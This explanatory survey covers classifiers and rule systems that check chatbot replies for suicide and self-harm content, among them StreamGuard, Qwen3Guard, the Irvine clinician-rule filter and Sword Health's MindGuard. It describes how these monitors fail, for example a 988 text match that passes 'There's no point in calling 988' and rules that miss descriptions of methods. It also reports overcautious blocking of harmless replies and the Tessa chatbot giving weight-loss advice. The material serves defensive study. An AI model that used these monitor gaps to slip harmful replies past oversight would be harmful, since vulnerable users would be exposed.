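To make a training target, the team cut off a reply partway through and had four language models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from the Qwen2.5 family, write four endings each. The version of Qwen3Guard for finished text then scored the 16 completed replies. The target for that point in the reply is the average score:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O_m$$

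*M* is the number of endings, and $O_m$ is the harm score of the reply with ending *m*, from 0 to 1. If the judge gave four of the 16 completed replies a score of 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.25. The target for the last token of the original reply is that reply's actual label.

These averaged targets let the filter learn that the same opening can lead to different outcomes. An opening such as "I" or "The" usually gets a low score because most replies that begin that way are harmless. If each token instead received the label of the finished reply, those words would count as harmful whenever they began a harmful reply.

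Writing 16 endings for every token would take a lot of compute, so the team made targets only for replies to unsafe prompts, covering most of the early tokens and fewer of the later ones. In use, StreamGuard stops a reply when two tokens in a row score above 0.5.

How the team combined the 16 scores affected how readily the filter stopped replies. When the target was the highest score instead of the average, StreamGuard stopped 95.1% of harmful replies in time, up from 92.6%, but its false alarm rate on a set of difficult harmless replies rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the lowest score reduced the false alarm rate slightly, to 4.1%, but StreamGuard stopped only 82.5% of harmful replies in time.

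#### The comparison with Qwen3Guard

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard's streaming version on the same 813 harmful replies that Zhao and colleagues had used. They counted a stop as on time if it came before the end of the first harmful sentence. These are the results for the largest versions, with Qwen3Guard set to treat controversial replies as unsafe:

| Measure | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard, streaming |
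|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six sets of replies | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Harmful replies stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Harmful replies stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Harmful replies missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Difficult harmless replies stopped | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 replies and Qwen3Guard about 64, with almost the same false alarm rate. The result was less clear for the middle sizes, where StreamGuard missed fewer harmful replies than Qwen3Guard (4.8% versus 6.3%) but stopped more of the difficult harmless ones (6.0% versus 4.9%).

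The test is also a weak measure of how well prediction works. In 91% of the 813 examples, the reply's first sentence is already harmful, so a filter has little to predict. All of the examples are harmful and an early stop always counts as on time, so a filter that stopped every reply at its second token would get a perfect score.

The two filters also differ in their base models and training data, so prediction may not explain the whole difference. StreamGuard was trained using judgments from the version of Qwen3Guard that checks finished text, which is more accurate than the streaming version.

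StreamGuard is fast enough for live use. On a high-end graphics processor, its largest version took 9.5 milliseconds per token and its smallest took 2.4. A chatbot that writes 60 tokens a second takes 17 milliseconds per token, so either version would finish checking each token before the next one arrived. However, the largest version has eight billion parameters, as many as some of the chatbots it might check. Running it on every reply could roughly double the computation such a chatbot needs.

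### How much of the data concerns self-harm

None of these studies measures how well its filter catches replies that encourage suicide or explain how to do it. Li and colleagues don't report what share of FineHarm concerns self-harm or give detection results by type of harm, and Kavumba and colleagues don't report either for StreamGuard.

Zhao and colleagues define a category for suicide and self-harm, which covers encouragement and descriptions of methods. They test whether Qwen3Guard assigns the right category to a harmful reply, but this doesn't show how many self-harm replies it catches. Yu and colleagues use almost the same definition for one of SentGuard's eight categories but don't report separate results for it.

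A filter could score well overall and still do poorly on self-harm. If one in 20 of the 813 test replies concerned self-harm, there would be about 40, and a filter could miss half of them and still catch more than 97% of the whole set. Even if separate results for self-harm were available, 40 replies would be too few to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard, because a difference of three percentage points would be about one reply.

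Encouragement of suicide is also probably harder to catch early than most of the harm in these datasets. It may be one warm sentence near the end of a long, otherwise kind reply, so a filter that looks for several harmful tokens may find too few.

### Stopping a reply to a distressed user

Stopping a reply halfway can itself cause harm. Suppose a user writes that they can't go on, and the chatbot begins: "It makes sense that you want this to end, and you've been in pain for so long. But there are people who can help you get through tonight." If a filter cuts the reply off after the first sentence, or at the comma, as SentGuard could, the user sees only the part that seems to agree with them.

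A badly timed stop could also remove a warning from a factual answer, since an answer about a common medicine may give a number first and the warning afterwards. The user can't tell whether the chatbot has failed or refused to answer, and someone who has just disclosed a wish to die may feel the sudden silence as rejection.

Removing the unfinished text avoids leaving a partial reply on screen, but the user may notice that a sympathetic message has disappeared. Holding each chunk for checking can still interrupt the reply visibly, because the user has already received the earlier chunks. The only way to avoid a visible interruption is to hold the whole reply, which means a wait of about ten seconds in the worked example.

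Prediction can also stop a reply that would have ended well. Supportive replies often begin by naming the user's pain, and harmful replies can begin the same way. Suppose ten of 16 possible endings to "It makes sense that you want this to end" are harmful and six are supportive. The training target is then 0.625, and a filter that learned it accurately would stop the reply. If those endings were representative, more than a third of replies with this opening would have ended without harm.

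The real share could be much higher, because StreamGuard's targets show how four older models would finish a reply, and a chatbot with better safety training may finish it supportively nearly every time. The choice of models affects the filter. When the team used endings from a single Llama model, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful replies on time, compared with 85.9% for a single Qwen model. A developer could probably reduce unnecessary stops by using endings from the chatbot that the filter will check.

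Qwen3Guard's method is safer in this respect because it labels text as harmful only if the words so far are harmful in themselves. But it may react later or miss more harmful replies, as it did in Kavumba and colleagues' test. That test can't show which filter would be better for people at risk of suicide, because it didn't count supportive replies that a filter stopped too early.

At the first warning, an application could pause the display instead of ending the reply, let the model finish out of sight and then check the full text. In the worked example, this would add a wait of up to ten seconds, but only for flagged replies. If the full reply turned out to be supportive, the user would then see the rest of it. SentGuard's "uncertain" label could trigger this pause, since Yu and colleagues allow it to lead to either further monitoring or a stop.

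The application could also go back a few words and have the model continue differently. Zhao and colleagues tested this with CARE, which holds back 40 tokens at a time. When Qwen3Guard flags the text, CARE discards the held tokens and guides the model towards a safer continuation, with up to five attempts. On a set of mostly harmful prompts covering many kinds of harm, the share of replies that a language model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The average extra wait was about 70 tokens, or 1.2 seconds at 60 tokens a second. About one reply in seven was still judged unsafe, so an application would also need something to show when every attempt fails.

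## Clinician-written rules that check each reply

A classifier's score shows how closely a reply resembles harmful examples, but not what is wrong with it. Some researchers have therefore built filters around written rules, so staff can trace a blocked reply to a particular rule. The most detailed example for mental health comes from the University of California, Irvine, where two clinicians set the rules. An earlier, simpler proposal followed the failure of Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders.

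### The failure of Tessa

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) took the chatbot Tessa offline in May 2023, after it gave weight-loss advice to a woman with a long history of eating disorders. Tessa's designers had limited it to prewritten replies. But according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had since added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass's chief executive said the change was part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA said Cass had never told it about the change.

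Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, describe Tessa as purely scripted, which overlooks this feature. Their remedy works either way, because it checks each answer regardless of how the chatbot produced it. They propose middleware, a program that sits between the user and the language model and works in four steps:

1. A pattern match blocks messages that contain listed words or numbers, such as dieting terms.
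2. If the message passes, the language model writes an answer, followed by a verdict on whether the exchange breaks a written policy.
3. The application holds the answer in a buffer until it has read the verdict. It discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable.
4. Another pattern match scans the answer for forbidden content, even if the verdict was "safe".

Getting the answer and the verdict from one call to the model saves time and money. But the model then checks its own answer, so the same misunderstanding can produce both a harmful answer and a "safe" verdict. Only the pattern matches work independently of the model.

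Reddy and Reddy tested parts of this design on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google chatbot, using 100 prompts written by another language model, half of them unsafe. With no safety rules, the chatbot blocked 2 of the 50 unsafe prompts. A strict system prompt blocked 11, and pattern matching on the user's message blocked 26. The combined answer and verdict blocked all 50 and took about 1.2 times as long as the unprotected chatbot.

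The true recall could be as low as about 93% even with a perfect score on 50 prompts. The larger problem is that Reddy and Reddy report no false alarm rate for the 50 safe prompts. The prompts were about dieting and eating disorders, and the prototype had no working crisis detection or handover to a person, so the test provides little evidence about suicide.

### When the check itself fails

Discarding an answer because its verdict is unreadable is an example of fail-closed behaviour. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a filter that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data, lists four situations in which the filter blocks by default:

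- The classifier takes longer than ten seconds.
- Its answer isn't in the required format.
- The network or the service fails.
- The verdict isn't one of the permitted options.

The argument for this design is that a leak can't be undone, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer. That argument is weaker for a chatbot people use in a crisis, unless the application has a good fallback message.

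Some commercial filters instead let text through unchecked when they fail. If the content filter on Microsoft's Azure cloud service is down or too slow, the user's request still goes through without filtering, according to Microsoft's 2025 documentation. The response includes an error message showing that the filter didn't run, so a developer who wants to block unfiltered replies has to write code that checks for it.

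Outages and unreadable verdicts should be rare, but a filter can also fail closed whenever its assessment of the conversation is uncertain, which may happen far more often.

### How the Irvine system decides

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that reads the conversation and applies the policy in separate steps. Two clinicians, both doctoral trainees, defined and approved its rules. The researchers designed how it handles uncertainty.

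In Lyu and colleagues' system, a language model they call the extractor, Llama 3.3 70B, first answers a fixed list of questions about the user's message and the candidate reply. A separate program searches the reply for 988, the US suicide and crisis line, or 911, the US emergency number. Together these steps produce sixteen facts. If the extractor can't determine a fact, the system fills in a cautious default.

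| Part of the exchange | Fact | Default if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Thoughts of, plans for or steps towards harming oneself or others | Present |
| Message | Acute spike in distress | Present |
| Message | Mention of lethal means | Present |
| Message | Question about a quantity of medication | Present |
| Message | Level of distress, from none to high | High |
| Message | Level of impairment in daily life, from none to high | High |
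| Message | Context, such as self-harm or disordered eating | Self-harm |
| Reply | Any crisis resource | Absent |
| Reply | 988 or 911, found by text match | Absent |
| Reply | Suggestion to see a professional | Absent |
| Reply | Name of a medication | Present |
| Reply | Dose | Present |
| Reply | Instruction for taking a medication | Present |
| Reply | Numeric target, such as a calorie limit | Present |
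| Reply | Approval of the harmful behaviour | Present |
| Reply | Validation of the user's feelings | Absent |

No rule uses the last fact, which the system records only for later review.

The system then works out how severe the situation is. If *d* is the level of distress and *i* the level of impairment, the severity *S* is

$$S = \begin{cases} \text{crisis} & \text{if any of the first four facts is present} \\ \max(d, i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

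A user with moderate distress and high impairment therefore has a severity of "high". No combination of distress and impairment levels counts as a crisis without one of the four signals.

Finally, the system applies four checks:

| Check | When it applies | What counts as a violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis resource | Severity is "crisis", or the context is self-harm | The reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Replace the reply and give crisis resources |
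| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher | The reply doesn't suggest a medical or mental health professional | Keep the reply and append a referral |
| Medication | Always | The reply names a medication and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Replace the reply |
| Non-reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating | The reply gives a numeric target or approves of the behaviour | Replace the reply |

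A reply that violates none of these passes unchanged. If a reply violates several, replacing it takes priority over appending a referral.

#### One reply traced through the rules

Suppose a user writes, "I've tried everything and I can't get better." The chatbot's candidate reply is "That sounds exhausting. A therapist could help you work out what to try next."

The clinicians define an acute spike in distress to include statements of hopelessness about the person's own life, including "tried everything" and "can't get better". The extractor should therefore record a spike, which makes the severity "crisis". It should also record that the reply suggests seeing a professional and contains no medication, numeric target or approval of self-harm. The text match finds neither 988 nor 911.

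The reply violates the crisis-resource check and passes the other three, so the application replaces it. Small changes would lead to different results:

- If the reply also said "You can call or text 988 at any time", it would pass unchanged.
- If it said "You can call a crisis line" without the number, the application would still replace it.
- If the user had written "I can't take it any more" about a breakup, the definition would not count this as an acute spike. With moderate distress and no other signal, the original reply would pass because it suggests a therapist.
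- If the extractor couldn't decide whether the distress was acute, the default would be "present", and the application would replace the reply.

The original reply is kind and sensible, and it breaks the rules only by omitting a phone number. The system could append the number, as it does with a missing referral. Replacing the whole reply removes the part that responded to what the user wrote.

### What the formal proof guarantees

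Lyu and colleagues checked the rules with Z3, a program that proves logical statements. They proved seven properties, including that the severity is "crisis" exactly when one of the four signals is present. They also ran all 393,216 valid combinations of facts through the rules. Each led to exactly one outcome, and a reply passed only if it violated none of the checks.

These results rule out contradictions and gaps in the logic. Staff who know the sixteen facts can always recompute the verdict. But the language model supplies fifteen of those facts, and the proof doesn't cover its mistakes. If the model overlooks a sign of suicidal intent, the rules will produce the wrong verdict.

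The proof also can't show that the rules are good. The crisis-resource check matches the digits "988" without interpreting the sentence around them, so "There's no point in calling 988" would pass.

More seriously, none of the four checks directly forbids describing a suicide method, unless the description includes a medication along with a dose or instructions. A reply could describe another method, mention 988, suggest a therapist and still pass, as long as it contained no numeric target and the extractor didn't record approval of self-harm. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him replies of roughly this kind. Lyu and colleagues present the checks as requirements, not as a complete definition of safety, so a product would need another filter for instructions.

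Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a more general limit in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. For a language model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden reply and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. A rule that a reply must contain "988" meets this condition because a program can search for the number, but a rule about what a text would lead its reader to do may not meet it.

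The theorem sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use, and Amer and colleagues note that exact filtering remains possible when replies have a limited length. It is therefore no reason to give up on filters for suicide content. They advise writing policies for these filters with a tolerated error rate, because developers probably can't keep a promise never to release a harmful reply.

### The comparison with a language-model judge

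A simpler way to enforce a written policy is to give an ordinary language model the policy, the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and have it judge whether the reply follows the policy. The model needs no special training, but its verdict may be hard to explain.

Lyu and colleagues compared their system with a judge on 294 pairs of one message and one reply from an earlier study of how chatbots handle mental health crises. The judge, also Llama 3.3 70B, received the full text of the rules but not the result of the search for 988 or 911. The researchers had deliberately included many crises and rare cases, so the figures don't represent ordinary traffic.

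The two methods agreed on only 104 of the 294 exchanges (35%). This doesn't show which method was right on the other 190.

| Measure | Rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with 988 or 911 wrongly marked as lacking a crisis resource | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms on the crisis-resource check | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Violations of that check missed | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in a group chosen as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
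| Outcomes that changed between runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Average time per exchange | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

#### The judge's errors

The judge's most obvious error was marking 55 replies as lacking a crisis resource when they contained 988 or 911. When Lyu and colleagues gave the same model the extractor's questions, it identified a recognised resource in 54 of them, so it could evidently find the number but had misapplied the rule.

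Having the judge write out its reasons hardly reduced this mistake, which it still made on 54 replies. Written reasons helped more with the non-reinforcement check. Without them, the judge found 106 violations, but 19 of the 20 that the researchers examined contained neither approval of the behaviour nor a numeric target. With them, it found 35. Much of the disagreement about that check therefore came from how the researchers had prompted the judge.

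A developer could prevent the crisis-resource error by running the text match before the judge. When Lyu and colleagues corrected for this error and combined the judge's answers using their own rules for outcomes, agreement rose only to about 41%, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

#### The rules' false alarms

On the crisis-resource check, the rules wrongly flagged 48% of replies that had no violation, compared with 28% for the judge. These false alarms came from the half of the check that depends on whether the user is in crisis. The other half, a text match, doesn't miss a crisis line number that is there.

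The clinicians labeled 94 messages and considered the crisis-resource check relevant to 18 of them. The extractor found a crisis signal in 15 of those 18, but also in 30 of the other 76. When the chatbot answered one of those 30 messages without giving a hotline number, the system replaced the reply even though it had broken no rule.

Each method caught 11 of 13 violations, a recall of about 85%. With so few violations, the true recall could be from about 55% to 98%, so the test can't show which method is better at catching harm.

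The literal requirement for a phone number also affected some chatbots much more than others. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, two of the five models that wrote the replies, never gave 988 or 911. The rules blocked 92 of their 115 replies (80%), compared with 74 of 179 (41%) from the other three models. The models answered different mixes of messages, which may explain part of the gap. A developer could probably avoid many of these blocks by instructing the chatbot to include one of these numbers whenever a user seems to be at risk.

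### Other tests of judges and rules

A judge can agree with clinicians much more closely than this comparison might suggest. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on a form with 30 specific items. Four language models then filled in the same form. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus at 0.81.

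The form probably helped by breaking a broad question about safety into small ones, but the four judges still caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviours that the clinicians rated as having a high potential for harm. GPT-4o also gave lower ratings than the clinicians did for whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, a milder version of the Irvine judge's error with hotline numbers. Bentley and colleagues, who work for the mental health company Spring Health, designed the test to compare chatbots. Their judges read whole conversations afterwards, while a live filter would have to judge each reply before the user saw it.

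Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, tested another system that extracts facts and then applies rules. Their extractor gives each fact a probability, so a doubtful sign of harm might count as 0.3 instead of "present". The system acts when the probability that a reply breaks a rule exceeds 0.5. They ran it and a judge on 450 prompts about many kinds of harm, and had the chatbot revise its replies using each system's findings.

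With the rules, the chatbot gave harmful help on 0.5% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 6.0% with the judge. But it refused or needlessly limited its answer on 14.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 5.2%. The rules therefore prevented 11 more harmful replies across 200 unsafe prompts and caused 23 more unnecessary refusals or limited answers across 250 safe ones. This tradeoff would look worse in a product where harmful replies are rare.

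Rule systems may also give more consistent verdicts, although the evidence is mixed. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) converts a policy into small questions for inexpensive models and combines their answers with ordinary code. On a task unrelated to mental health, 5% to 7% of the system's verdicts changed at least once over five runs, compared with 26% and 37% for two leading reasoning models acting as judges.

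In the Irvine study, by contrast, the rules were slightly less stable than the judge when the model sampled its answers at random. One likely reason is that Mazza and Levi generate difficult examples to find questions the small model can't answer reliably, then reword or split them, whereas Lyu and colleagues' extractor has to answer some questions that call for clinical judgement, such as whether distress is moderate or high. Their judge also gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which may have made it steadier than the reasoning models. With random sampling turned off, its verdicts didn't change over three runs.

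### The cost of caution

Before and after the rules were revised, Lyu and colleagues also ran their system on 500 exchanges built from boundary prompts, which are health questions that sound risky but are harmless.

The revision first addressed whether self-injury without suicidal intent should require a crisis number, which the clinicians' rules had left unclear. One of the clinicians decided that it should, but that disordered eating alone should not. The revision also narrowed the definition of an acute spike in distress. On the messages the clinicians had labelled, it reduced false crisis signals from 55 to 30 out of 76, but it also caught fewer of the 18 relevant messages, 15 instead of 17.

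On the boundary prompts, however, the number of blocked replies rose from 30 (6%) to 80 (16%) after the revision. The revised system added a referral to another 364 replies and passed only 56 unchanged.

#### Why blocking rose

To find the cause of the increase, the researchers combined old and new parts of the system. Applying the new rules to the facts extracted before the revision changed only one of the 500 outcomes. When they applied the old rules to the facts extracted after it, the system blocked 74 replies. So nearly all of the increase came from the extractor, which had received reworded questions in the same revision.

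The narrower question about acute distress caused the model to produce output that didn't fit the required format in 56 exchanges. A repair program recovered the output but left acute distress as "unknown", which the system changed to "present" by default. This set the severity to "crisis", so the system replaced all 56 replies. In the other 444 exchanges, it blocked 24 replies (5.4%), slightly less than before the revision.

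Tracing the fault this way would be much harder with a judge, which gives a verdict without a list of facts. But nobody has tested whether such records help a reviewer find and correct mistakes. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), a companion paper that uses similar records to check training data, also leaves that question to a later study with human reviewers.

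#### Why the clinicians' default matters

The default for an unknown level of distress or impairment caused 359 of the 364 added referrals. Lyu and colleagues calculated that if the system had treated unknown facts as showing no risk, it would have passed 471 of the 500 replies unchanged, added five referrals and blocked 24. If it had instead sent every exchange with an unknown fact to a person, reviewers would have received 431 of the 500.

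The clinicians kept the cautious default after the researchers showed them its downside. An unneeded referral does little harm on its own, while a missed crisis could be fatal. But if nearly three quarters of the answers to harmless health questions end with advice to see a professional, users may learn to ignore that advice.

Many of these unknowns may come from unclear instructions rather than real doubt about the user. The extractor's instructions didn't specify whether to answer "none" or "unknown" when a message contained no evidence of distress. Most health questions contain no such evidence, so a clearer instruction might remove many of the referrals without changing the default. Lyu and colleagues haven't tested this.

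Relaxing the default would do much less to reduce the false alarms in the comparison with the judge. Treating unknown facts as showing no risk would have changed only two outcomes in those 294 exchanges, because the extractor had usually returned a definite answer, which was often wrong.

#### Why the system isn't ready

Lyu and colleagues state that the system isn't ready for users, because so few of the boundary prompts passed unchanged. They tested it with only one extractor and rules from two clinicians, and its list of crisis numbers covers only the United States. If a chatbot recommended a British helpline to a British user and the system judged the situation a crisis, it would replace the reply. The check also takes 14 seconds on average, which is too slow for most live chats.

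The system also reads only one message and one reply. In the earlier example of the note to a neighbour about a dog, an extractor given only the request and the note could mark distress and signs of crisis as absent rather than unknown. The cautious default would then have no effect, because it applies only to facts marked unknown.

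## Sword Health's use of the whole conversation

The company Sword Health has built two systems that read the whole conversation so far, not just the latest exchange. MindGuard, released in February 2026, is a pair of classifiers that judge the user's latest message in the context of the conversation. A larger system, described in July 2026, uses a similar classifier to change how the chatbot answers.

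MindGuard is an input filter, and the July system acts before the chatbot writes its reply, so neither checks the finished text as an output filter would. But both detect whether the person who will read the reply is at risk, which reply filters usually miss.

### What the user's risk adds

A description of a suicide method is dangerous whoever asked for it, while the earlier note asking a neighbour to take a dog is dangerous only for some users. A system that judges both the user and the reply can treat these cases differently:

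| | Reply encourages suicide or explains a method | Reply looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| User has shown no sign of risk | Block | Release |
| User has shown signs of risk | Block | Check whether the reply ignores the danger or helps the user prepare |

Mila's classifier sees only the reply, so it can't distinguish between the two cases in the right-hand column. ROOST lists better use of context and support for longer conversations among the remaining work on the classifier.

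Judging the user's risk also adds a source of error. If the system misses the risk, an ordinary-looking reply still gets through. If it flags risk where there is none, someone grieving for a brother may have to answer questions about their own safety. The system also needs to detect when the danger has passed, because an early disclosure stays in the conversation after the user has calmed down.

### How Sword Health trained MindGuard

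Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, worked with clinical psychologists to define three categories for a user's message:

- **Safe:** no sign of imminent risk. This includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work".
- **Self-harm:** direct or indirect suicidal thoughts, questions about methods, or a past attempt linked to current thoughts.
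- **Harm to others:** threats or violent plans against identifiable people, or abuse or neglect of a dependant.

The categories are based on what a clinician would do next, so a message about a painful subject can still be classed as safe. Sword Health's announcement, *MindGuard*, gives the example of a past suicide attempt, which calls for a different response than a current intention. The company argues that unnecessary interventions erode trust and make people less willing to talk about these subjects.

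Real conversations that fit the two risk categories are rare, so the team wrote roughly 300 scenarios with help from clinicians. The language model GLM-4.6 played the patient in each scenario, often starting with small talk and becoming more desperate. Another model, which wasn't given the scenario, played the therapist.

GLM-4.6 then labelled each of the patient's messages five times, and the majority label became the training label. It was given the whole conversation, including later messages, whereas MindGuard is given only the conversation so far. The later messages help GLM-4.6 interpret an early hint, but they could also lead it to mark a message as risky when nothing up to that point showed any risk. That would train MindGuard to raise false alarms.

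The result was 5,812 labelled messages, about 38% of them unsafe. Farinhas and colleagues used them to train two versions of Qwen3Guard, with four billion and eight billion parameters. They limited each training example to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. Conversations that continue for weeks can be far longer, and the published tests don't show how well MindGuard handles them.

### The test on 1,134 messages

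For the test set, ten licensed psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot. Three other psychologists then labelled each patient message before seeing the chatbot's reply to it. The set has 1,134 messages from 67 conversations.

All three psychologists agreed on 94.4% of the messages, but most of these were plainly safe. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.57 out of 1. Only 42 messages were unsafe, 20 for self-harm and 22 for harm to others.

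Farinhas and colleagues measured how well each classifier ranked the messages by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_u n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\mathbf{1}[u_i > s_j]$$

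Here $u_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of the $n_u$ unsafe and $n_s$ safe messages. Each term in the sum is 1 if the unsafe message scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and one half if they tie.

Suppose two unsafe messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first unsafe message scores higher than all three safe ones and the second scores higher than two, so the classifier ranks five of the six pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. Unlike AUPRC, which OpenAI uses, AUROC doesn't fall when harm becomes rarer, so a classifier can have a high AUROC and low precision.

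| Classifier | AUROC | False alarm rate at 90% recall | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard, 4 billion | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |

At 90% recall, the larger MindGuard would catch about 38 of the 42 unsafe messages and wrongly flag about 34 safe ones, or one false alarm for every two conversations. That rate would be intolerable if each flag blocked a reply, but it may be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot ask how the user is.

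On self-harm alone, the larger MindGuard performed about the same as the largest gpt-oss-safeguard. At its default setting, MindGuard caught 15 of the 20 self-harm messages and wrongly labeled 13 safe messages as self-harm. Gpt-oss-safeguard also caught 15 and wrongly labeled 12 safe messages as self-harm. MindGuard's advantage at this setting came from harm to others, where it caught all 22 messages and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 15. With only 20 self-harm examples, MindGuard's true recall for self-harm could be from about 51% to 91%.

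### MindGuard paired with a chatbot

Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether the classifier made a chatbot safer. They wrote 145 scripts in which a simulated patient begins with something ordinary, such as stress at work, and reveals a crisis at a set point. When MindGuard flagged a message, the application instructed the chatbot to respond to the danger. They ran each script five times, for 725 conversations in total.

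With GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, the smaller MindGuard reduced the share of conversations in which the chatbot missed the crisis from 25.1% to 7.6%. Harmful engagement, meaning replies that might normalise, encourage or assist dangerous behaviour, fell from 13.7% of conversations (about 99) to 3.3% (about 24). The best general-purpose classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, only halved harmful engagement.

GLM-4.6, which had labelled MindGuard's training data, also judged the outcomes. If it tends to miss some kind of risk, the test would probably miss it too. Every script contained a crisis, so the experiment couldn't measure the harm done by false alarms. The published rates also combine suicide with threats to other people.

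The remaining 24 conversations are a good reason to check the reply as well. Some may have been harmful because MindGuard missed the crisis, and others because the chatbot received the instruction and still answered badly. An output filter might stop harmful replies in both cases.

### A reply written under a clinical protocol

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe the larger system, which works in four steps:

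1. A classifier with four billion parameters, trained in the same way as MindGuard, reads the user's message and all the earlier turns. The team tuned it for high recall.
2. If it flags the message, a second model, GPT-5-chat, compares the conversation with a written clinical policy. This "pass-gate" clears exaggeration, academic discussion and past events with no sign of current risk.
3. If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the application adds a protocol to the chatbot's instructions.
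4. The chatbot writes its reply under that protocol, which stays in force over later turns while the risk continues.

Under the protocol, the chatbot should respond to self-harm by acknowledging what the user has disclosed, without playing it down, and stating its concern. If the danger seems imminent, it should encourage the user to contact a crisis service such as 988 and then continue the conversation. If the signs are ambiguous, it should first ask what the user means.

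The pass-gate is meant to reduce false alarms. On single messages from an NVIDIA dataset, it cut the false alarm rate from 10.0% to 1.6%, while recall fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. On Reddit posts about mental health, it cut the rate much less, from 7.5% to 5.9%.

In the example of the note to the neighbour, the classifier should flag the user's statement that this will be their last weekend alive, and the pass-gate should confirm it. The protocol would still be active a few messages later, when the user asks for the note, so the chatbot would have a reason to ask about the user's plans before helping with the dog.

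However, the published outline of the protocol doesn't mention requests of this kind or include an instruction for the chatbot to withhold information about methods. The system relies on the chatbot's own safety training for both, and nothing blocks the note if the chatbot writes it anyway.

### What the psychologists found

To test the system, Areias and colleagues had a language model play 200 patients based on real posts about mental health. Each patient talked to GPT-5-chat and to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. When the system first confirmed a risk, the researchers continued the conversation twice, once with the protocol and once without. Both versions had the same history, which makes the comparison fairer than one between two separate conversations.

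Five outside psychologists labelled the transcripts. They found risk in 264 of the 400 conversations with the system switched on, and the system detected it in 92% of these. It also flagged 15% of the 136 safe conversations. None of its self-harm alarms was false, so these false alarms were all for harm to others.

This standard was lenient because a conversation counted as risky if even one psychologist saw a risk. When the researchers required a majority, the false alarm rate doubled to 30%, but there were still no false alarms for self-harm.

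#### Late detection

Recall was only 57% for individual messages. A conversation counted as caught if the system flagged it at any point, even several messages after a psychologist had first seen the danger.

| When the system first flagged a risky conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Before any psychologist | 5 |
| At the same message as the first psychologist | 146 |
| One message later | 37 |
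| Two or more messages later | 55 |
| Never | 21 |

In 113 of the 264 conversations, or 43%, the user therefore received at least one reply without the protocol after the point where a psychologist saw a risk. Some of this delay is a matter of opinion, since psychologists who saw a risk in the same conversation put its start at the same message only 61% of the time. But a single reply can do serious harm, so a filter that checks every reply for encouragement and instructions would still be useful during the delay.

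#### Better replies

The psychologists also judged how the chatbot responded to the risk in each conversation, without being told that they were comparing two systems. Areias and colleagues estimated these shares after allowing for differences between the raters:

| Response to the risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with protocol | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
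| Appropriate | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Ignored, dismissed or encouraged the risk | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The weaker chatbot improved most and ended up level with the stronger one. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the psychologists often disagreed about what was appropriate. For GPT-5-chat, it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points.

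Most of the gain came from improving replies that had been too weak, such as those that offered a general list of resources when the user needed a direct recommendation. Replies that ignored or encouraged the risk were already rare, so the study is good evidence that a protocol makes replies more helpful, but much weaker evidence that it prevents the replies an output filter is meant to catch.

The patients were simulated, and real people in a crisis may be less consistent and harder to read. Areias and colleagues rated the chatbot's response only in conversations that involved risk, so they don't know how the protocol affected safe conversations that the system flagged by mistake.

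### Guiding the reply or blocking it

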